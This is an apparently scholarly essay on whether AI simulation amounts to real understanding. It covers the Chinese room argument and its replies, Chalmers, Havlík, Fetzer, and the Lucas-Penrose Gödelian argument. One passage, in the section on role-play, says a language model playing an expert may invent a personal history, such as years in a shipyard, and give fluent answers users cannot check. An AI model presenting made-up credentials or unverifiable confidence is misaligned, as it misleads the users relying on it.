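Translation is less straightforward, because whether a program translates French correctly depends partly on what French speakers do, as well as on its own organisation. A traveller who runs a French menu through a translation program gets a real translation and can order the right dish. But if French speakers swapped their words for fish and chicken overnight, the program would run exactly as before and mistranslate the menu. A human translator who hadn't heard about the change would make the same mistakes, so this dependence on other people doesn't distinguish the program from a person.

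### Is understanding organisational?

Whether a simulation of understanding is understanding depends on which account of understanding is right. On a model-based account, understanding means having and using the right representations, and a system could still do both if it were made of a different material. An ability-based account requires the abilities to explain and predict, which could also survive a change of material. If understanding requires a certain history, we can't infer it from organisation alone, because two systems could have the same organisation today and very different pasts, like the real Château Latour and the perfect copy. If it requires experience, the answer depends on whether experience is itself a matter of organisation.

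Searle could therefore accept Chalmers's principle without giving up his own view. He thinks intentionality is a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation to depend on specific biochemistry, so he would deny that the principle applies to understanding.

Chalmers argues that a simulation can have mental properties if it reproduces the organisation they depend on. He divides these properties into psychological ones, such as belief and learning, which are defined by their causal role, and phenomenal ones, which concern how things feel. A causal role is a kind of organisation, so psychological properties are organisational almost by definition. For phenomenal properties, he imagines gradually turning one system into another with the same organisation but different experiences, and argues that the system could not notice the change. Harnad replies that Chalmers guaranteed this result by stipulating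 that behaviour stays the same, so a person whose feelings disappeared during the process would have no way to report it.

Harnad also offers an explanation of why people make an exception for minds. Anyone can see that nothing orbits in a simulated solar system, but thinking is visible only to the thinker, so nobody else can see whether a simulation of thinking leaves out something essential. This would explain how people could be wrong about simulated minds, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Harnad claims that some physical properties beyond computation may be essential to thinking, but he doesn't identify them. His case seems easier to make for feeling than for working out whether ice floats in alcohol, which we can describe entirely in terms of what leads to what.

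### Behaviour, process and material

So far, this report has used "simulation" for several different relations. The philosopher James Fetzer names each one separately and uses "simulation" only for the weakest. Suppose a child adds 47 and 38 on paper by adding 7 and 8, writing 5, carrying 1, and then adding 4, 3 and 1.

| Fetzer's term | What the second system shares with the first | Something that stands in this relation to the child |
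| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | The same outputs for the same inputs | A calculator that adds in binary |
| Replication | The same or similar processes as well | A program that adds column by column and carries |
| Emulation | The same kind of material as well | Another child who uses the same method |

A calculator really adds, so the weakest relation, matching outputs, is enough for addition. Block's conversation machine is meant to show that matching outputs isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the system produces its replies. Searle requires more than the right program but less than emulation, since he would accept a machine made of a different material if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

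A language model simulates human answers in Fetzer's sense, though imperfectly. It does not emulate a person, because it runs on computer chips. (Neither would a computer that modelled every neuron in someone's brain, although people often call that "whole brain emulation". On Fetzer's definitions it would be a replication.)

It is much less clear whether a language model replicates the processes behind human answers. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, but doesn't directly require it to use the same processes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* examines whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures that can reasonably be compared to human understanding. One model could do both if it recalled a textbook sentence to answer whether ice floats in water, but compared densities when the liquid was alcohol. Even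 if its processes were quite unlike ours, it could still understand, just as a calculator can add even though it works in binary.

### Havlík's case for duplication

Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that language models duplicate the understanding of language and don't just simulate it. His first example is a program that does neither well. It has 27 pictures, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. When someone asks for a "red circle on the sea", it can find the right picture by matching the words to a list, without understanding them. A modern image generator makes a new picture each time and varies the redness, the circle and the sea. Havlík admits that this doesn't prove that the generator understands, because a sceptic can always say that it only behaves as if it does, and that we have no unambiguous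 criterion for telling the two apart.

His conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that a system can understand without being aware that it understands. In support, he points out that people sometimes understand language unconsciously. The assumption is plausible, but it only removes an obstacle to his conclusion and doesn't show that the conclusion is true.

Havlík also rejects the gap Searle saw between syntax (the rules for handling symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean). A system has to tell dots from dashes to follow any rule about Morse code, and Havlík counts this as minimal semantic content from which richer meanings can develop. But a coin-sorting machine can tell large coins from small ones without any of its states being about money. Telling signs apart is necessary for using them meaningfully, but it doesn't explain how they come to mean anything.

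Havlík's argument depends mostly on his last assumption, that the meaning of a word is its place in a web of relations to other expressions. He holds that pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat" only helps to synchronise language with the world. If he is right, meaning is organisational, and a model that reproduces the web has the meanings themselves. Chalmers's principle would then support Havlík's conclusion. But anyone who thinks that the word "ice" must be connected to ice in some way will reject both the assumption and the argument.

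Havlík also has some empirical evidence against Searle, who in 1984 contrasted the enormous computation a computer would need to recognise a face with the single glance a person needs. Neural networks now recognise faces on ordinary digital computers, and Havlík concludes that not all the brain's abilities are specifically biological. That seems right about recognition, which we judge by its results. But Searle had already allowed that a machine can have an ability without intentionality, as his adding machine does, so face recognition doesn't refute his main argument.

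Havlík also claims that language models and brains process language by similar mechanisms, which would make the models replications in Fetzer's sense. He concedes that evidence for this was still hard to find in 2023, because nobody could interpret the models' inner workings. He gives a coherent account of how a language model could duplicate understanding, but he doesn't show that any model does.

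### Playing someone who understands

Language models also simulate in the way that actors do. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, usually that of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers yes or no for a while, and finally names something that fits its answers. If the user has it generate the last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In that case, it was playing someone with an object in mind, and had never settled on one. (A model that wrote down its choice in a hidden chain of reasoning before the first question would have settled on one.)

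A model might portray an expert's understanding in the same way, without having it. To test this, someone could ask a model to play a novice and then an expert, and give it the same puzzle in both roles. A barge loaded with iron is floating in a closed lock, and the crew throw the iron overboard. Does the water in the lock rise or fall?

The model's answer as the novice is that the water rises, because the iron is now in it. This is wrong, but we can learn very little about the model from the mistake, because teachers can imitate their pupils' mistakes, and the model could also have copied this one from its training text.

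When playing the expert, the model answers that the water level falls. While the iron is on board, it displaces its own weight of water. On the bottom, it displaces only its own volume, which is less water because iron is denser than water. The model uses the same parameters to play both characters, so the novice's mistake does not show that the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

The expert is harder to fake. An actor can play a physicist by reciting lines that someone else wrote, but a model that faces a new question has to produce the answer itself. The questioner might ask what would happen if the cargo were timber that floats, or if the crew hung the iron from the hull on a cable without letting it touch the bottom. In both cases the water level stays the same, because the boat and cargo still float, together or separately, and push aside their own weight of water. A confident tone isn't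 enough to get these answers right. Memory or luck might account for one or two, but they become less plausible explanations as the model answers more such questions correctly.

So a performer can easily portray less understanding than it has, but it can't keep portraying more in front of people who can check. Most users can't check, which is often why they are asking, and a fluent wrong answer may look as expert to them as a right one. Even when a model gets everything right, part of the role is still pretence. Its character may mention thirty years in a shipyard that never happened while giving correct answers about the barge.

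On an ability-based account, a model that could keep this up across the whole subject would understand the subject, whatever character it was playing. Haugeland describes two objections to such a conclusion. The "poor substitute" objection is that the machine will eventually fail to act as if it understands. The "hollow shell" objection is that however well the machine acts, it lacks something that real understanding needs, such as consciousness, original intentionality or caring. Asking more questions about barges can test only the first objection.

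In 1981, Haugeland thought the "poor substitute" objection much more likely to succeed. But according to *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), he also came to believe that understanding requires taking responsibility, which he called "giving a damn". On that view, a model could answer every question about the barge and still only be playing the expert if it didn't care whether its answers were right.

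## The Chinese room argument

In his best-known argument, Searle grants that a computer might answer questions as well as any native speaker, but argues that it would still understand nothing if all it had was the right program.

Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, which wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. In another, he is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Neither story states whether he ate it, but anyone who knows how restaurants work will answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Schank's programs stored this sort of knowledge in what the group called scripts and gave the same answers.

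Searle distinguished two views of such programs. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and he had no objection to that. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and the program explains how people understand.

### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't confident he could tell it from Japanese. He then receives a second batch of Chinese, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions", or that they call the symbols he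 hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

The same people also give him English stories and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's. He knows an English story is about a hamburger, but the Chinese stories are just squiggles to him.

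The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Strong AI makes a claim about every system that runs the program, so a single exception would refute it. Searle is more cautious about whether programs explain human understanding. He runs a program for Chinese without understanding the language, and he sees no reason to think that a program is responsible for his understanding of English. He admits that this doesn't prove that programs contribute nothing to understanding.

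*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the example for treating a language with more than a billion speakers as unintelligible. But the argument doesn't depend on Chinese. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle invites readers to consider any language they don't understand.

A few critics reject the second step. Larry Hauser points out that the man may be wrong even if it seems obvious to him that he understands nothing, because people can understand things without being aware of it. But the man lacks more than the feeling of understanding. If someone put a hamburger and a bowl of soup in front of him and asked in Chinese for the hamburger, he could hand back a polite reply without knowing which dish to pick up. Most critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this settles the matter.

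### From form to meaning

In 1984, Searle restated the argument without the room:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

A program is formal in the sense that its rules pick out symbols by their shape and never refer to their meaning. This doesn't imply that the symbols have no meaning. A library might tell its staff to put every returned book with a red dot on a separate trolley. The dot means that another reader has reserved the book, but a new assistant can follow the rule without knowing this. The philosopher Georges Rey makes the same point about computer programs, whose symbols usually have meanings even though the rules for handling them don't refer to those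 meanings.

Chalmers attacks the argument with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody confuses a recipe with the baking, and Chalmers thinks the Chinese room argument confuses a program with running it in the same way. A program that isn't running can't add two numbers. Strong AI is a claim about running programs, which are physical processes in which each state causes the next.

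Searle replied that the only causal power a program itself contributes is the power to produce the next stage of the program. Anything else that a particular machine can do is irrelevant, because the same program could run on a machine that can't do it. Recipes also differ from programs because they name their ingredients. A cake needs something like flour, whereas a program can run on silicon chips or water pipes. The different machines that run it have only a pattern of causes in common. This is a fair reply, but it makes the third premise much harder to defend, because Searle now needs to show that no pattern of causes, however complicated, is sufficient for meaning. That is far less obvious than the claim that marks on paper have no meaning by themselves.

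Few people deny the second premise outright, but philosophers disagree about what mental contents are. Chalmers (1992) points out in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that Searle means contents that a mind has regardless of its surroundings. Searle wrote that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the same mental states, although most of them would be false. Hilary Putnam and many later philosophers hold instead that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's causal contact with the world. On Putnam's view, a brain that had always been in a vat could not even wonder whether it was in one. If Putnam is right, a program alone may well be insufficient for meaning, but connecting the computer to the world in the right way might supply what is missing.

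In 1990, Searle called the third premise true by definition "at one level", because formal elements are those with no intrinsic meaning. But if it is true by definition, it leaves open whether a running computer contains only formal elements. He also held that the Chinese room demonstrates the premise, in which case the premise is only as secure as the thought experiment.

Some theories of meaning give reason to doubt the premise. On one kind of theory, a state represents kiwis because of its links to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". On another, it represents kiwis because kiwis cause it in the right way. A computer could have states of either sort. Searle accepts neither kind of theory, but he can't reject the first kind just by citing the third premise, since anyone who holds such a theory already denies that premise.

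### Does the whole system understand?

The most common reply, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stock of symbols and the paper he works on.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle also finds it incredible that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with some bits of paper could produce something that does.

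The memorising answer assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too. Jack Copeland's counterexample is that parts of our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, yet most people who can catch a ball can't solve a tensor equation. To the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replied that they aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. The man certainly knows no more than that about the Chinese symbols, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem does.

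Other critics develop this into the virtual mind reply. They think running the program might create a new mind, which is neither the man nor the room, just as a games console can run a character whose abilities differ from the console's. The philosopher David Cole notes that if someone asks in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not describe Searle's breakfast. A program might also answer questions in Korean, expressing quite different memories and opinions from those in its Chinese answers. Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his ignorance of the language doesn't show that nobody there understands it.

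A distinct personality is weak evidence of a distinct mind, though. Sherlock Holmes has opinions and habits that differ from his author's, but he is fictional and understands nothing. The physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that some disembodied understanding would result. Penrose is appealing to intuition, as Searle did in his remark about bits of paper.

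Even if the man in the room could read Chinese, he would still follow the rules by shape, and his knowledge would play no part in producing the answers. We wouldn't credit the program with understanding just because its operator knew Chinese, so it is hard to see why we should deny that it understands just because he doesn't.

Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason for saying that the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and he disputes that right answers are enough. He is right that his critics haven't shown that the system understands. But he set out to refute strong AI, which requires showing that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the man can tell us only that he himself doesn't.

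*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that supporters of the systems reply can't say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it, and considers instead what the rulebook must contain. Someone outside could ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. No finite list of replies, like the one in Block's conversation machine, covers every sum, so the rulebook needs a general method. For example, the man might follow rules for adding column by column and carrying, which gives 12,390, without realising that the symbols are numerals. On a model-based account, a system that uses such a method has at least part of what it takes to understand addition. Searle would say that the system, like his adding machine, calculates but understands nothing.

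### Cameras, water pipes and other minds

Supporters of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They would put the computer in a robot with a television camera and arms, so that it could see and handle hamburgers. Searle first notes that this concedes his point against strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on something besides the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees them only as more symbols.

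The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running the right program isn't sufficient for having beliefs, but he rejected Searle's answer to the robot reply. He argued that Searle had shown at most that a man passing symbols around is the wrong kind of link between a robot's states and the world, not that every link is wrong. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right link was. So supporters of the robot reply have to give up strong AI as Searle defined it and still have to say which connections would be enough. Searle has to explain why none would be, and the man's ignorance of where the symbols come from doesn't explain it.

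Supporters of the "brain simulator reply" imagine a program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. They argue that if we deny that the program understands, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaces the program with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and a man who opens and closes valves according to English instructions. The right answers come out at the end of the pipes, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

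In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. Nobody can report from inside a plumbing system, so we have to rely on the feeling that plumbing can't understand. Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A walk through an enlarged brain wouldn't reveal any understanding either.

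Paul and Patricia Churchland compare such intuitions to a bad physics experiment in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory is correct, but waves from a hand-held magnet oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. We may likewise fail to recognise understanding in a man who opens valves one at a time. Dennett goes further, arguing that speed is essential to intelligence because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings won't survive long. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

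A further objection starts with a real brain and changes it gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Otto, whose neurons fail one by one. Surgeons fit a radio-controlled substitute beside each failed neuron. Searle operates the substitutes from his room by following a program, and each one behaves just as the lost neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. Searle seems committed to saying that Otto would keep speaking normally but eventually stop meaning anything by it, as Zenon Pylyshyn concluded in 1980 about a similar case with computer chips.

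Harnad's objection to Chalmers applies here too. Otto's behaviour stays the same by stipulation, so his failure to complain is no evidence that his understanding survives. But the case is still awkward for Searle, because Otto can explain why ice floats, work out what happens in alcohol, and pick out a hamburger. Searle has to hold that Otto lost his understanding at some point, but can't say when or what difference it made.

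According to the other minds reply, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so we should also attribute understanding to a computer that behaves the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends him on this point, arguing that critics confuse a question about knowledge with one about what exists. The distinction is a good one, because a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery even if nobody can detect it.

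However, we can say that a forged banknote isn't genuine because the central bank didn't issue it. Searle needs to identify what a simulation of understanding lacks. If this missing feature makes no difference to behaviour, it seems that natural selection couldn't have favoured creatures that had it. He could reply that the feature is a by-product of how brains produce behaviour, but he would then have to explain why it matters so much to understanding a story about a hamburger.

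### What brains have

Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program, but he accepted that machines can think. He held that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that people can think and some program describes what their brains do.

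In 1990, Searle added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds. He inferred that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast, though it doesn't need to burn anything. He wrote that, for all we know, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

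Searle argues that a program doesn't guarantee understanding, but both sides often overlook that a particular computer could still have it. If a chip happened to have the right causal powers, the computer would understand, though not solely because of its program. The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt make a related distinction. They grant that Searle refutes the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they think a computer can still be programmed to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding, and that some programs already meet them.

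Searle thinks understanding is as likely as lactation to depend on the specific biochemistry that produces it. His best evidence is that known mental phenomena have specific biological causes. For example, certain kinds of thirst arise when the peptide angiotensin II causes neurons in the hypothalamus to fire. This shows how human bodies produce thirst, but not whether anything else could. Human blood carries oxygen with haemoglobin, which contains iron, while lobster blood uses a protein that contains copper, so neither of these specific chemistries is necessary for carrying oxygen.

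The comparison with milk is weaker still. Milk is a substance, so a process that doesn't produce the right fats, sugars and proteins doesn't produce milk, and we can test for them. Nobody has found a substance that the brain secretes when a person understands why ice floats. We can observe the person explaining, predicting and correcting mistakes, and a machine made of other materials could do all of that. Pylyshyn accused Searle of treating intentionality as if it were such a secretion. Margaret Boden argued that, for psychology, the brain's chemistry matters because of the information-bearing functions it supports.

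Searle could reply that understanding includes a conscious state, and that conscious states may need particular chemistry, as thirst perhaps does. That would strengthen the comparison, but it assumes that understanding requires experience, which Searle did not defend in his 1980 argument. By 2010 he was describing the argument as demonstrating that running a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". Without that assumption about experience, we have no more reason to expect understanding to depend on biochemistry than on organisation.

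### Rules that nobody wrote

Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, but a language model follows rules that nobody wrote, since training sets its weights. In 1990, Searle had already answered the suggestion that neural networks escape his argument. He wrote that an ordinary computer can compute, one step at a time, anything that a network computes in parallel, and that the man in the room can do the same. He also imagined a "Chinese gym" full of people who speak only English and play the parts of the network's nodes. None of them understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean.

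The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, calls Searle's version fallacious. He later explained that although no player understands Chinese, it doesn't follow that the gym as a whole doesn't; no neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.

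In principle, the man in the room could run a modern language model by hand. For each token, he would do roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. With 100 billion weights and one operation a second, a single token would take him more than 6,000 years. He could also train the model by hand, because the adjustments to the weights are calculations too. So it makes no difference to Searle's logic that nobody wrote the model's rules. Searle said that his argument applied to whatever formal principles anyone put into the computer.

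What the man's ignorance shows depends on whether he is running a traditional program or a neural network. Chalmers points out that in a traditional program, a single symbol such as ELEPHANT is supposed to stand for elephants. If the man shuffles these symbols without knowing what they mean, the program's basic units seem to have no meaning. In a network, no single node or connection is supposed to mean anything. If anything represents elephants, it is a pattern of activity across many nodes. The man multiplying numbers is working below the level at which meaning is supposed to appear, so we should expect him to find none. Chalmers concludes that networks are less vulnerable to Searle's argument, which doesn't establish that their patterns have meaning.

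Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese room persuades people because they picture a static rulebook whose workings are hidden, and that modern learning systems don't fit this picture. Kim's evidence includes a finding that models trained on different kinds of data come to arrange their internal representations in similar geometries. This is a good reason to distrust the picture, but a model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers a question, so the man in the room could still work from a static, though enormous, book. The shared geometry is better evidence about whether models contain the right representations than about whether those representations have original intentionality.

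The philosopher Tom Pashby argues that language models, unlike the rule-following machines Searle had in mind, are dynamical systems described by physics. He also argues that they can be said to understand English because they learn patterns in how people use it. The first point doesn't distinguish language models from Schank's computer, which was also a physical system. The second is more promising, but it depends on whether patterns of use are enough for meaning.

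Searle's recent defenders sometimes rely on the wrong evidence too. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues that the Chinese room argument still works against current models, citing their hallucinations and their failures when the context changes. These failures support the "poor substitute" objection, but Searle assumed that the room's answers were flawless, so his argument would be no weaker if the failures stopped.

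Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* more directly attacks the claim that computers have syntax but no semantics. It uses a simple graph to illustrate how a model represents words. One axis measures how lethal an animal is and the other how fast, so a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A language model does something similar with thousands of dimensions, and words with related meanings end up close together. Models that also process images can connect the word "apple" to pictures of apples. According to Nonzero, Searle's rulebook contains no such map of meanings, so his argument doesn't apply to these models.

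But Searle placed no limit on what the rulebook could contain, so it could include the map. The man would look up (8, 3) and (10, 10) without learning anything about snakes or tigers. An image from a camera would reach him as more numbers, as it did in the robot. The map does give us a reason to think that the system's answers depend on how lethal and how fast the animals are, even though the man knows nothing about either. A person labelled the axes in this example, but nobody labels the dimensions of a real model, so researchers have to work out what, if anything, they stand for from the model's behaviour and internal states.

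## Whether human understanding can be computed at all

Searle granted that a computer might answer questions as well as any Chinese speaker. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies even this, because he thinks human understanding involves something that no computer can simulate. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he distinguished four positions on awareness and computation, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, restates:

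| Position | What produces awareness | Can a computer simulate the brain's activity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Carrying out the right computation | Yes |
| B | The brain's physical activity, but not a simulation of it | Yes |
| C | The brain's physical activity | No, not properly |
| D | Nothing that science can explain | Leaves this open |

Searle holds B and Penrose holds C. In *The Mystery of Consciousness*, Searle (1995) writes that computers can simulate the mind just as they simulate the weather, and that Penrose rejects even this "weak AI". Chalmers points out that D is about explaining awareness, while the other positions are about producing it, and he accepts both A and D.

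If C is true, no program can simulate human understanding perfectly, so we don't need to ask whether a perfect simulation would be genuine understanding. The four positions are about awareness, but Penrose's main argument for C is about mathematics.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In his first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning there is at least one true statement about whole numbers that it cannot prove.

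Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also check that proof and so prove that G(F) is provable. But G(F) states that it is not provable in F, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore doesn't prove G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

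Penrose uses Turing's version, which is about programs that never stop. One of Searle's examples is a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Suppose we number all the programs that take a single number as input, and have a reliable procedure, A, for recognising some of those that run forever. Given the numbers q and n, A stops only if program q would run forever on input n. If we always give A the same number twice, A is a program with a single input, so it is on the list, say at number k. Now we give A the pair (k, k). If A stopped, program k would run forever on input k. But that is the same calculation as the one A is doing, so it would both stop and run forever. It must therefore run forever. We have shown that program k never stops on input k, but A can't show this because it would have to stop to do so.

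### From the theorem to the mind

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines, and Penrose later revived the argument. The version in Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, is roughly this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures everything that a mathematician could, in principle, see to be true in arithmetic.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F).
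3. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
4. So F doesn't capture everything that the mathematician could see to be true.

The same reasoning applies to any other formal system. Lucas holds that every machine corresponds to a formal system, so he concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms only makes a new system, with a new Gödel sentence that it can't prove. The same happens if a programmer makes the machine add Gödel sentences automatically, because the rule for adding them is then part of the machine, and the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a truth that it can't produce.

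His argument needs only one thing that a mind can do and the machine can't. He doesn't claim that minds are better than machines overall, and he calls the question the machine can't answer "niggling, even trivial".

### Knowing that F is sound

The third step is the weak one. Gödel's argument shows that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and, as Chalmers notes, F can prove that conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. (Penrose usually asks whether F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. For the kind of sentence his argument needs, soundness and consistency are equivalent.) Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but F is supposed to capture all of their insight and might be as complicated as a brain.

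Turing (1950) had already replied that although we can prove that any particular machine has limits, people had merely asserted that the human intellect has none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes C. H. Whiteley's example sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. We wouldn't conclude from this that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

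Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind*, argues that Penrose has shown only that no program we can know to be sound captures all our mathematical ability. This leaves open the possibility that a sound program does so, but that we can't know it is sound. Putnam imagines a program that simulates a mathematician's brain, printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Every rule the mathematician knowingly relies on could be sound, and the program could generate exactly those rules, without anyone understanding the program well enough to know this.

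In the book, Penrose argued that we could recognise F's soundness by inspecting its parts. We would see that its axioms were true, and we could hardly be relying on rules we found "fundamentally dubious". Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain needn't have recognisable axioms and rules. It might be a large network that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the network.

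Penrose (1996) replied that a program of this sort was logically possible but very far-fetched. Mathematicians can establish some results that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Our remote ancestors had no use for such results, so he found it hard to see how natural selection could have produced an algorithm for finding them. He thought natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a computational capacity for general reasoning could also have been useful to our ancestors and later worked for set theory.

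He also argued that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the learning procedures that produced its program, even if they couldn't understand the program itself, and could use those procedures to construct the corresponding formal system. But knowing how a system learned doesn't show that everything it learned is true. Developers who know how they trained a language model still can't infer that all its answers are correct.

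The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He also reports Gödel's more cautious conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. To show that the mind surpasses every machine, Penrose would have to rule out such unsolvable problems. But Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, points out that Penrose allows that human insight may not be able to tell, for every program, whether it stops.

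### Mistakes

Mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. In standard logic, a system with even one contradiction can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so an inconsistent machine would escape Lucas's argument. Lucas answers that people aren't inconsistent machines, because they don't assert everything and they withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. Penrose likewise says he is concerned with what mathematicians could see in principle, once they had corrected their errors.

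Putnam replies that a program simulating people who change their minds about what they have proved would also have to revise its conclusions, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. He adds that Penrose's ideal mathematician is not an actual one. Even if no program could produce all of ideal mathematics and nothing else, a program might still describe what goes on in somebody's brain.

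Searle makes a similar point by distinguishing an algorithm that a mathematician follows from one that describes what happens in the mathematician's brain. A program can simulate a brain without being a method for proving theorems, just as a program can simulate the Brazilian economy without being a method for getting rich. The brain simulation would reproduce the mathematician's wrong answers as well as the right ones. This seems to me the most direct answer to position C, the claim that no program can simulate a brain, because Penrose's argument is about a program that gets mathematics right.

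A computer could also simulate anyone in a trivial sense. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, objected that a person's total output is finite, so some program could reproduce it, much as Block's machine reproduces conversations. Penrose answered that our observations of the planets are also finite, but we don't treat them as an arbitrary list with no bearing on physics. And whoever supplied the program with correct mathematical answers would need to understand mathematics.

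### Penrose's second argument

Penrose complained that most reviewers had missed his main argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. He imagines a mathematician who reasons as follows. Suppose that F captures all my methods of proof. My methods are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F plus the statement that F captures my methods. That statement is true by supposition, so F′ is also sound, and G(F′) is true. But F′ can't prove G(F′), which I have just derived from the same supposition. So F doesn't capture all my methods.

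Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument, but he eventually traced the trouble to the assumption that mathematicians know for certain that their own methods are sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if we say nothing about computers. A reasoner who can do arithmetic and think about her own beliefs can form a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would be wrong. If she is certain that her beliefs are sound, she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she now believes it, and she is wrong. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't be certain of it.

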